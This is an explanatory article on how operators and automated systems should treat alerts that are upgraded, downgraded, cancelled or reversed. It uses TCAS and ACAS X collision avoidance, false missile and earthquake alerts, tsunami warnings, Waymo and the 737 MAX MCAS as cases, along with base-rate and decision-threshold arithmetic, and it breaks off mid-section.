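# Handling Reclassified Alerts from Automated Monitors in Safety-Critical Systems

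## What a reclassified alert is and why it is hard to handle

A reclassified alert is a warning from an automated system that changes after it has been issued. The system, or a person checking it, may raise or lower the severity, withdraw the warning, or relabel what the system detected, often while someone else is still deciding how to respond. This happens in driverless cars, cockpits, hospitals, tsunami centres and missile-warning posts. The person on duty then has to judge whether the newer information should replace the older.

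On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software then sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five ordinary cars also passed the bus, according to the US accident investigator's preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

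Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles over a defect that could make them pass school buses after first slowing or stopping. A month later, on 9 November 2026, the US road-safety regulator opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the school bus violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

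### The basic terms

A monitor is an automated system that watches a process and raises alerts. An alert is the monitor's signal to a person or another system that danger may be present. *Alarm Fatigue and Patient Safety* (Ruskin and Bliss, 2019) follows a scheme that uses "alarm" for danger already under way and "alert" for danger that may follow. The broader definition of "alert" given here covers both.

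The label is the class that a monitor assigns to what it has detected, such as "bicycle", "school bus" or "gun". In October 2025, a camera system at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, labeled a bag of Doritos as a gun, and police then handcuffed the 17-year-old who had the bag in his pocket, according to Salon's *AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026).

A false alarm is an alert raised when there is no danger. A miss is the opposite error, in which a real danger raises no alert. A monitor's threshold is the strength of evidence at which it raises an alert. With the same sensors and software, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the sensible setting depends on how serious each error is. Ruskin and Bliss write that makers of hospital equipment deliberately choose high sensitivity to avoid missing real events, and that clinicians often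 ignore the alerts as a result.

How much to trust an alert depends on two more quantities. The base rate is how often real danger occurs among the cases the monitor examines. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that signal real danger.

### Five kinds of reclassification

A reclassification is any later change in an alert's label, severity or status. The changes fall into five kinds:

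- Upgrade, where the severity rises: on 16 January 2022, after a volcanic eruption in Tonga, Japan's weather agency raised Iwate Prefecture from a tsunami advisory to a tsunami warning.
- Downgrade, where the severity falls but the alert stands: on 29 November 2026 a US warning centre cut a tsunami warning for the Aleutian Islands to an advisory.
- Cancellation, which declares that there is no danger: on 4 December 2025 the US Geological Survey (USGS) withdrew an alert for a Nevada earthquake that had never happened.
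- Repeated switching between labels: on 3 June 1980 a US military display showed incoming missiles, cleared, and then showed missiles again.
- Reversal of the recommended action: a collision-avoidance system tells an airline crew to climb and then, moments later, to descend.

A single alert can be reclassified more than once. Iwate's tsunami warning came at 02:54, was downgraded to an advisory at 11:20 and ended with a general cancellation at 14:00. *Preliminary Observations and Impact in Japan of the Tsunami* notes that people had trouble getting and responding to such a sequence of updates.

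The Nevada cancellation was simple because there was no earthquake. Bad readings from five seismometers led ShakeAlert, the USGS early-warning system, to warn phone users of a magnitude-5.9 earthquake. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes three of the readings to faulty communications, one to a broken instrument and one to local noise. Once the warning was out, staff who keep watch around the clock checked the data and judged the alert false, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025).

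An alert that switches repeatedly is more bewildering. The display in the 1980 case belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bomber force and received processed data from NORAD, the North American air defence command. According to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the Secretary of Defense to the President, the screen showed 2 missiles, then 200, and then 2,020 six minutes after the first indication. Twelve minutes in, the Pentagon's command centre also began to show 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed. Hart and Goldwater's Senate inquiry, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), reports that along the way SAC's screen had gone blank and bomber crews who had started their engines had shut them down.

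The cause was a faulty chip that randomly replaced zeros with 2s. Duty officers concluded within minutes that the data were bad because no satellite or radar showed a launch, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different things. Hart and Goldwater still asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began while bad data were coming in.

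In a reversal, unlike the cases above, nobody withdraws the alert. TCAS II, the standard collision-avoidance system for airliners, issues "resolution advisories" that tell a crew to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. If the other aircraft does not follow its own advisory, the manoeuvre that was safe may become the dangerous one, and the system has to reverse its instruction. A pilot who took the reversal as a sign that the danger had eased would be making a serious mistake. TCAS II did not always reverse an instruction when it should have. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar describe this weakness, which European analysts reported, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) traces a proposed correction to 2004. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the later version 7.1 improved the logic for cases in which one aircraft chases the other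 vertically.

### Why a cancellation is usually right, and what happens when it is wrong

Suppose a monitor examines a million cases, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. It detects 99% of the dangerous cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No danger | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

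Precision is 99 divided by 10,098, or 0.98%. Only about one alert in a hundred is real, although a salesman could fairly describe the monitor as 99% accurate. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of dangers detected and *f* the share of harmless cases that set off an alert,

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is this small, false alarms far outnumber true ones. Better detection hardly helps, since a monitor that caught all 100 dangers would still have a precision of 0.99%. Precision would rise to about 50% if false alarms were cut to 1 in 10,000 harmless cases, or if the original monitor were used where 1 case in 100 is dangerous.

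Real counts can be more lopsided. According to Hart and Goldwater, US missile-warning posts held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Four events went to the next level of conference. None reached the highest level, which would have brought in the President, so an officer who dismissed all 147 without looking would have made no mistakes.

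In the invented example, a second check that cancels 95% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of the real alerts would cancel about 9,499 false alarms and 5 real alerts. An operator who trusts a cancellation would then be right 99.95% of the time. But cancellations made by tossing a coin would be right 99% of the time, because 99% of the alerts are false. A long run of correct cancellations is therefore weak evidence that the check is any good. The check should be judged by the share of real alerts it cancels, but real alerts are so rare that measuring this share may take years. In this example, the check raises the number of unanswered dangers from 1 to 6.

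The sum also assumes that the check can tell real dangers from false ones, which requires the right evidence. Two earthquakes off Sumatra in 2010 had the same magnitude, 7.8, and drew similar tsunami warnings, which the authorities later cancelled. The April earthquake produced no significant tsunami, but the October one produced a wave that killed more than 400 people. Manta, Occhipinti and colleagues (2020) explain in *Rapid identification of tsunamigenic earthquakes using GNSS ionospheric sounding* that some earthquakes raise much larger waves than their magnitude suggests and are hard to identify quickly with conventional methods. Someone who saw only the magnitudes and alert histories could not have told the two events apart, although this does not show that the cancellation caused the deaths.

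A wrong cancellation can do more harm than a missed alert, because people who had begun to protect themselves stop. In Hilo, Hawaii, in May 1960, many people left when the sirens sounded. According to USGS, the first waves were only a metre or two high, so many residents went back home before the highest wave struck at 1:04 in the morning. They had concluded that the danger was over, although no official had cancelled the warning.

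Chilean officials called off a tsunami warning after an earthquake in 2010, and prosecutors later charged eight people with negligence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *8 charged with negligence after calling off 2010 Chilean tsunami warning*. According to the account given at the trial, emergency offices received reports confirming the tsunami between 5 and 6 in the morning but did not issue an alert until 8:52, after the sea had struck almost the whole coast. Elsewhere, warnings for the same earthquake overestimated the danger. Hundreds of thousands of people in Japan headed for higher ground, but waves there and in the 52 other countries and territories under warning were smaller than expected, according to CTV News' *Experts defend tsunami warning after Chile quake*.

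### What the operator is there to do

Operators meet reclassified alerts in three different jobs, and advice that suits one can be bad for another.

An airline crew that receives a TCAS advisory carries out a prescribed response. According to guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, an "immediate and correct crew response" is essential, and a crew that does not respond takes on the responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart. The pilots are not asked to establish first whether the other aircraft is a threat. When the alert is reclassified, they receive a new instruction, and the difficulty is carrying it out in time.

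Waymo's remote agent and the staff who checked the Nevada data were each verifying an alert. A verifier has to answer a question with some evidence and little time, and that answer is the reclassification. In Austin, there was no further check to catch a wrong answer before the car's next movement.

Supervising a system that acts by itself means monitoring it and intervening when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight by these two activities. It distinguishes handover, in which a person takes over because the system has failed or reached the limit of its competence, from error detection, in which a person notices bad behaviour and decides whether to override it. Both are hard if the relabelling happens inside the software, as it did in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

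The duties of a post can change over time. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had a prescribed response to any indication of attack, which was to alert the bomber and tanker crews. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare the data coming straight from the sensors with the data from NORAD.

### Three views, and where they part

SAC's old orders and its new ones correspond to two of the three main views on how to handle alerts that may change:

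- Act at once: take the protective step as soon as the monitor raises an alert, and keep to it until someone clears the alert.
- Check first: confirm the danger before an alert reaches anyone who must act on it, so that the alerts that do arrive are few and dependable.
- Grade the alerts: show how serious or how certain the danger is, update the display as the evidence changes, and leave the response to the operator's judgement.

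Each approach is defensible. The 1980 memo defends SAC's practice of starting engines even on ambiguous data as a precaution to protect the aircraft, and no bomber left the ground. The Nevada alert is a reason to check more carefully before sending an alert, though USGS also insists on keeping its detection extremely fast. For hospitals, *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, repeats the advice to tier alerts by severity and let only the severe ones interrupt clinicians.

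People who disagree about how to handle reclassified alerts accept the same base-rate arithmetic. They disagree largely about facts, beginning with whether a new label means less danger. IBTimes UK's *Alaska Rocked by Powerful 7.4 Earthquake* reported that in the Aleutians in November 2026 the warning centre told residents not to assume that the downgrade made them safe. The centre cancelled the advisory that same evening. At SAC, the changes in the numbers were a clue that the equipment had failed. Operators should follow a new label if label changes usually track changes in the danger, but holding to the first response looks wiser if they mostly reflect errors in the monitor.

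Another dispute is whether false alarms cause alert fatigue, a slower or weaker response to alerts after exposure to many that needed no action. AHRQ cites a hospital whose intensive-care monitors produced 187 warnings per patient per day. In 1980, after three false missile warnings in two weeks, the Secretary of Defense promised the President that repeated false alarms would not cause a real one "to be ignored". A policy of acting on every alert undermines itself if fatigue is strong, but mainly takes time and effort if it is weak.

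Someone must also be able to check an alert in time and get the result to the people who need it. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which leaves time for a telephone call, but a mid-air conflict leaves almost none. *TCAS RA Reversal*, an aviation safety article, quotes a warning that a delay of a few seconds could leave an air traffic controller looking at an instruction that the system has since reversed. Even when there is time to check, the result can fail to reach the right people or be poorly communicated. Until June 1980, NORAD had no display of what its own equipment was sending to the other command posts. Chile's navy got a warning to the president in 2010 but later acknowledged that it had been unclear, as RTÉ's *Chile officials criticised over tsunami alert* reported.

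## The case for acting at once until the alert is cleared

The argument for acting at once is that some dangers leave no time to check whether they are real, and that a needless response is often a very small loss compared with the harm it might have prevented. Once the response has begun, the operator should stop only when the system clears the alert or new evidence shows that the danger has gone.

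Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *C* the cost of responding and *M* the cost of the harm if nobody responds. If a prompt response prevents the harm, responding is worthwhile whenever

*p* × *M* > *C*.

In the invented example above, about 1 alert in 100 was real. Acting on all of them still makes sense if the harm from ignoring a real alert is more than about 100 times as bad as a needless response. A mid-air collision is far more than 100 times as bad as an unplanned climb of a few hundred feet, so a pilot who believes an alert is probably false can still be right to act on it. This reasoning assumes that a needless response is never disastrous, which is roughly true of a short climb but much less true of responses by some automatic systems.

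### How TCAS II turns a closing distance into an instruction

TCAS II, the airliners' collision-avoidance system, is the most developed example of this approach. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, devices that reply with the aircraft's altitude, and tracks each aircraft's distance, altitude and bearing without any help from the ground. Its alerts depend mainly on time. The computer estimates how many seconds remain until the two aircraft are closest, and how many until they are at the same altitude:

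time to closest approach = 3,600 × distance (nautical miles) / closing speed (knots)

time to same altitude = 60 × altitude difference (feet) / vertical closing speed (feet per minute)

Normally both times must fall below a threshold before the system raises an alert. Two aircraft that are closing very slowly could drift dangerously near each other without crossing either threshold, so the designers added fixed minimum distances. The time thresholds lengthen with altitude, as the FAA sets out:

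| Altitude of own aircraft | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above the ground | 20 s | None |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above the ground | 25 s | 15 s |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s |

At 8,000 feet, two aircraft closing at 450 knots would get the first alert when they were 5 nautical miles apart and the second at about 3.

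The first alert is a traffic advisory. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic", and the crew looks for the other aircraft and prepares for a possible instruction. Pilots must not leave their assigned path in response to a traffic advisory alone.

The resolution advisory is the instruction. The computer projects the other aircraft's path to the point of closest approach and compares an upward manoeuvre with a downward one. It normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can achieve the required separation without doing so. The required separation ranges from 300 feet at low altitude to 700 feet at the highest. The computer then generally chooses the least disruptive instruction that provides the required separation.

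If both aircraft carry TCAS II, their computers exchange messages once a second so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The first computer to select a direction restricts the other to the opposite one. Occasionally both select the same direction at once, and the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches.

The advisory can still change, and crews hear different words for each change:

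- Strengthening: if the other aircraft manoeuvres in a way that spoils the plan, "climb" may become "increase climb", which raises the required rate from 1,500 to 2,500 feet a minute.
- Reversal: if a stronger climb would not be enough, the crew may hear "Descend, descend NOW".
- Weakening: if the aircraft reach the required vertical separation early, the instruction becomes "level off", so that the crew does not stray further than necessary from its assigned altitude.
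- Removal: once the aircraft begin to move apart, or the computer can tell that they will pass well to one side of each other, the crew hears "clear of conflict" and returns to its assigned altitude.

"Clear of conflict" describes where the aircraft are now, not whether the original alert was justified, so it is far more dependable than a cancellation based on someone's second opinion. TCAS also doesn't need a latched alert, one that stays on until a person clears it, because the system keeps measuring the condition that made the situation dangerous.

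Crews have more trouble with advisories that weaken. According to the FAA, pilots often fail to notice the change, and many do not want to start back towards their assigned altitude until they hear "clear of conflict". An aircraft that holds to its first response can stray far enough to conflict with others that had no part in the original encounter, even though holding on feels safe.

### What ten seconds of checking would cost

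The designers of TCAS allowed pilots five seconds to begin the first manoeuvre and two and a half seconds for any later one. Suppose a crew flying level at 8,000 feet hears "climb" 25 seconds before the two aircraft are closest. If the pilots begin after five seconds and accelerate upwards at a quarter of *g*, they will be about 460 feet higher when the aircraft pass, well above the 350 feet required at that altitude. If they spend another ten seconds checking the alert, as they easily could in a radio exchange with a controller, they will have gained only about 210 feet.

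Safety studies described by the FAA estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number without it, but would also cause some that would not otherwise have happened. Needless manoeuvres also proved more disruptive than the designers had expected. Early analysis of radar data suggested that 90% of conflicts needed an altitude change of less than 300 feet, but in service pilots often moved much further and disrupted controllers' plans. Reducing those deviations was one aim of version 7.0, which airlines began to install in late 1999.

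A crew may still decline a TCAS advisory if following it would endanger the flight, or if the pilots have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can keep clear by eye. Warnings about the ground and dangerous wind shear take priority over TCAS. A vague feeling that the alert is wrong does not count as new evidence.

### Two instructions at once

A crew may receive a TCAS advisory to climb while a controller is telling them to descend. Under FAA guidance, the crew should follow the advisory. The controller usually cannot see the advisory unless the pilots report it, so the controller does not know which way the other aircraft is about to go. Once the crew reports an advisory, the controller must not give them contrary instructions and is no longer responsible for separating their aircraft from others until the encounter is over and normal separation has returned.

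EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, had seen crews respond poorly to advisories before this led to any deaths. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002) described seven events, in five of which poor responses had reduced safety. In one of them, a controller gave an avoiding instruction opposite to the advisory. While the bulletin was being prepared, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany.

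On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. The Tupolev's crew received the controller's instruction to descend and the TCAS advisory to climb at about the same time, according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site. The cockpit recording, published with the German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), shows that the crew noticed the contradiction. One member pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. Another answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller.

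The Tupolev's crew descended, although their TCAS had told them to climb. The 757's crew was also descending, following the matching advisory from its own TCAS. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's TCAS strengthened its instruction to "increase climb". The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, according to the BFU's timeline, and all 71 people on board died.

The investigators put only part of the blame on the Tupolev's pilots. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the final report criticised the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide most. It also found that international rules on how to respond to advisories were ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. The Tupolev's crew did act at once, but they were following the controller's instruction.

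The Überlingen collision is the standard argument for following TCAS over the controller, and a good one. But it also counts against the view that prompt obedience is enough, because the 757's pilots did what they were supposed to do and still died.

TCAS did not reverse either crew's instruction at Überlingen. That collision, and a near-collision in Japan in 2001 where pilots also flew against an advisory, prompted the change for vertical chases in version 7.1. The US standard for the new version was approved in June 2008, six years after Überlingen. SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1* calls the change transparent to flight crews, who still follow the latest advisory.

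### How often pilots follow the advisory

Pilots follow advisories much less often than the rule suggests. Fortune (2015) reported a EUROCONTROL study of more than 800 flights in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action. The figure was 36% for follow-up advisories. Some of the difference may come from harder encounters, since a second advisory often means that the first manoeuvre is not working. But it also suggests that crews handle a changed instruction worse than a first one.

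A later study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), used a year of radar data from the busy centre of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. It examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. About one in seven (169) then changed, and in 19 encounters the advisory changed at least once more.

In *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski classed only 38% of the same study's advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, crews manoeuvred in the opposite direction or did not follow the advisory. The international federations of pilots and controllers, IFALPA and IFATCA, were alarmed enough to issue a joint reminder, *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, which gives the figure for opposite manoeuvres alone as 34%.

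Those figures make pilots look less compliant than they are, as the researchers explain. Their first method used the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. The standard model gives a pilot five seconds to react, and going from level flight to a descent of 1,500 feet a minute then takes another 3.1 seconds. With a tolerance of 300 feet a minute, a standard response from level flight just passes. But if the aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet a minute when the crew hears "climb", a pilot who responds correctly will be climbing at only about 450 feet a minute after eight seconds, and will fail the test.

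Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that requires no more than the aircraft could have achieved. They still found that crews had flown a substantial number of advisories incorrectly. Compliance improved markedly twelve seconds after the advisory, but crews were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. Compliance was lowest for instructions to climb or descend. FlightGlobal reports that it never exceeded 30% for these, however long they lasted.

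Radar data cannot show why a crew did not respond. The FAA attributes most such cases to pilots who could see the other aircraft or were flying parallel approaches in good visibility, and some of those crews were within the rules. Flying in the direction opposite to the advisory is harder to excuse. The radar study found that the vertical distance between aircraft improved when crews followed the advisory correctly and worsened when they did not, so disobeying it was not, on the whole, good judgement.

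Bad wording caused some of the wrong responses to alerts. Older versions of TCAS said "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" when a crew needed to climb or descend more slowly, and some pilots increased their vertical speed instead. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", even where a smaller change would have been enough, because an operator who must act within five seconds needs an instruction that requires no interpretation.

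### ACAS X and the price of a reversal

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand and had to patch them when encounters such as Überlingen exposed a gap. For its successor, ACAS X, they specify how bad each outcome is and let a computer derive the rules. Kochenderfer (2010) explains the underlying method. At each moment the aircraft are in some state *s*, meaning their positions and speeds, and the system can take some action *a*, such as staying silent or calling for a climb. What happens next is partly a matter of chance. The best action is the one with the lowest expected future cost:

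*J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [ cost(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *J*(*s′*) ]

Here *J*(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from state *s* onwards, and P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability of moving to state *s′* after taking action *a*. A computer on the ground solves this for all the states in the model and stores the results in a table that the aircraft carries. The other aircraft's exact position is uncertain in flight, so the system weights the costs in the table by the probability of each possible position and takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

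A near-collision carries a huge penalty and an alert a small one. FAA slides on tuning the system list further penalties for reversing an advisory, strengthening it and changing the aircraft's vertical speed. To illustrate with invented numbers, the penalties could be 10,000 points for a near-collision, 10 for a new alert and 50 for a reversal.

| Situation | Chance of near-collision if nothing changes | Chance if the system acts | Expected cost of no change | Expected cost of acting | Cheaper choice |
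|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert yet | 0.08% | 0.01% | 8 | 11 | Stay silent |
| No alert yet | 0.20% | 0.02% | 20 | 12 | Alert |
| "Climb" in force | 0.60% | 0.30% | 60 | 80 | Keep "climb" |
| "Climb" in force | 0.90% | 0.30% | 90 | 80 | Reverse to "descend" |

In the third row, reversing the instruction would halve the risk of a near-collision, but the system still does not reverse it. Position estimates fluctuate from second to second, so a system that reversed at every small advantage would have the crew alternately climbing and descending. The penalty keeps an instruction in place until the case for changing it is strong. If the designers set the penalty too high, the system would keep a bad instruction for too long, as TCAS did at Überlingen.

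Choosing these numbers takes judgement. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the team first optimised ACAS X to increase safety and reduce alerts, and later tuned it to suit everyday operations as well. According to the FAA slides, a computer searches for good settings and stops periodically so that analysts can revise the search criteria.

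NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites US studies which found that ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% and cut the overall rate of alerts by 65%. The safety figure comes from simulations of real encounters, because no airline was yet using the system when the NTSB published its findings in January 2026, more than seven years after engineers had completed the standard. If the figures hold up in service, they weaken a common objection to acting at once, that it leads to too many needless manoeuvres. A better monitor can raise fewer alerts and prevent more collisions without requiring the crew to check anything.

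### The limit near the ground

TCAS blocks resolution advisories, its instructions for avoiding a collision, when an aircraft is descending below 900 feet. On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet's crew had heard the alert "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds earlier. At a greater height, a resolution advisory could have followed.

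The pilots' airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. They were flying a demanding curved approach at night, and the two spoken words did not indicate where to look. The NTSB found that they did not detect the helicopter until about one second before impact. It concluded that TCAS worked as designed but was ineffective because of its altitude limits and alert criteria. It mainly blamed a helicopter route too close to the runway approach and heavy reliance on pilots to keep their aircraft apart by eye, among other failures.

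The 900-foot limit once made sense because early systems raised advisories in landing aircraft about others waiting on the ground to take off. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had revised the limits to reflect this.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident for the investigators. Letting the existing TCAS give instructions down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than 65%, and ACAS Xa with the same lower limit reduced it by more than 90%. With its current limits, ACAS Xa would have given the crew a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but still no instruction, so a better monitor does not help much if a rule blocks its instructions when the danger is greatest.

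The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, responding within five seconds to the first and within three to any later ones. Real crews in Europe fell far short of that, so the true benefit would probably be smaller. Lower limits might also bring back some of the needless alerts. Between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. Only some of those encounters would have triggered an instruction, but even a small share could mean frequent interrupted landings. The NTSB asked the FAA to determine whether lower limits are safe and, if so, to require them.

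### Machines that act by themselves

One remedy for late or wrong pilot responses is to automate the first response. Airbus has equipped its A380 and A350 to fly resolution advisories automatically, partly because it worried that pilots would react too slowly or make mistakes, according to 50SkyShades.

Automatic emergency braking does something similar for cars. It uses a camera, radar or both to estimate the time until the car hits whatever is in front, and applies the brakes if the driver has not. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour towards a stationary one can stop in about 11 metres if it brakes hard on a dry road. At 30 miles an hour it would cover that distance in 0.8 seconds, and most drivers need longer than that just to get a foot on the pedal. A warning therefore has to come early, when the evidence is weaker, whereas automatic braking can start later and still prevent the crash.

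Acting also seems to work better than warning. In 2017 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared the crash records of cars with and without these systems. Cars with warnings alone had 27% fewer crashes in which they hit the car in front, and cars with both warnings and automatic braking had 50% fewer.

Automatic braking systems sometimes brake for no reason. Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars in 2021 because a software fault could cause false collision warnings and sudden braking. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator stepped up an investigation into unexpected braking in about three million Hondas, after reports that included crashes and injuries. A car that stops without cause on a motorway may be hit from behind. Uber's engineers feared needless braking, so they suppressed it in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

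The same regulator's 2024 rule making emergency braking compulsory included tests for false activation. A car must drive over a steel plate in the road, and between two parked cars, without braking hard. The carmakers' trade association still objected that the rule would make cars brake earlier than the drivers behind them expected.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the strongest counterexample to the view that machines should act at once. Its large engines tended to push the nose higher when it was already high, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two.

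On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots raised it, and the software pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before they lost control, and 189 people died. In March 2019, another faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. The software responded to an apparent danger for as long as the signal lasted, as an advocate of acting at once would want. It did not use the pilots' repeated corrections as evidence that the signal might be wrong.

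Because false actions can kill, the inequality at the start of this section needs another term for the harm they do. Defenders of automatic action can reasonably reply that MCAS was badly designed and that Boeing's later changes show what a safer version needs. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and switch itself off if they disagree substantially. MCAS now acts only once for each high reading, and it cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the controls.

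In the invented example, requiring two independent monitors of the same quality to agree would cut the false alarms to about 100 and raise precision to about 50%. But about two dangers in 100 would go unanswered instead of one. The benefit shrinks if the same fault can affect both monitors, as with the false Nevada earthquake, when five seismometers gave bad readings together.

Limited authority is probably the more dependable protection, because it works even when every sensor is wrong. A TCAS advisory normally moves an aircraft by a few hundred feet, whereas the original MCAS could repeat its action until the aircraft became unflyable.

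The 737 MAX had an override, but it was not easy to use, because it worked only if the crew recognised the fault early and kept their speed down. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, cut the power to the tail's trim motor and landed safely. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and the next day's crew did not find the remedy. The Ethiopian pilots did cut the power, but by then they were flying too fast to turn the trim wheel by hand.

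It makes sense for MCAS to switch off when its sensors disagree, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. But if a driverless car switched off its emergency braking for the same reason, there might be nobody to brake instead.

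## The case for checking before an alert is raised

MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on a single faulty sensor. Where real danger is rare, most first detections by monitors are wrong too, and checking again may take only a few seconds. A person who answers a needless alert has to stop other work, find out what happened and then return to what they were doing. People who favour checking first conclude that a monitor should not send anyone an alert it is about to withdraw. It would then be easier for people to follow a rule of acting on every alert.

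### How strong the evidence must be

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertain evidence, shows where to set the threshold. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard calculation, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome (a correct alert, a miss, a false alarm or a correct silence) by its probability and adds the results. The best threshold gives the largest total.

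The rule follows in three steps. Let *q* be the probability of danger once a reading has come in. Alerting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × the cost of a false alarm, and silence has an expected cost of *q* × the cost of a miss. The monitor should therefore alert when

*q* / (1 − *q*) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss.

The likelihood ratio of a reading is how many times more probable that reading is when danger is present than when it is absent. By Bayes' rule, *q* / (1 − *q*) equals the likelihood ratio multiplied by *b* / (1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate as before. Putting this into the inequality gives the threshold:

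likelihood ratio > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The harm of a miss here means the extra harm compared with a correct alert. With this definition, the rule agrees with the inequality in the case for acting at once, where the operator bears the burden of the response even when the danger is real.

Suppose that 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous and that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, which might take up ten minutes of an operator's time. A monitor should then alert when the likelihood ratio is above 9,999 ÷ 1,000, or about 10. The invented monitor that detects 99% of dangers and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless cases has a likelihood ratio of 99 when it detects something, so it should alert even though nearly all its alerts will be false.

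| Case | Base rate | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Danger ten times as common | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Danger ten times as rare | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| False alarms ten times as costly | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Misses ten times as costly | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

If the threshold is 100, this monitor falls just short of it and needs more evidence before it alerts. If the threshold is 1, the operator should respond unless the evidence counts against there being a danger.

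The harm from a false alarm also depends on how busy the operator is. Spending ten minutes on one matters little on a quiet night, but it may matter a great deal if it delays the response to a real alert.

In some work, a monitor is worth using only if it raises very few false alarms. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that predict when a robot arm is about to fail at a task. It saved the state of simulated robots at intervals and replayed each attempt from those points with different interventions, 128,340 times in all. When the only response was to stop and start again, the break-even false-alarm rate depended on the base rate and the costs in the same way as in the formula above. Even an ideal detector that caught every failure immediately would break even with false alarms on only 2.0–3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded. The rate was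 this low because stopping a doomed attempt saved only some time, whereas a needless reset lost a success. It would be higher if failures caused damage.

### Waiting for more readings

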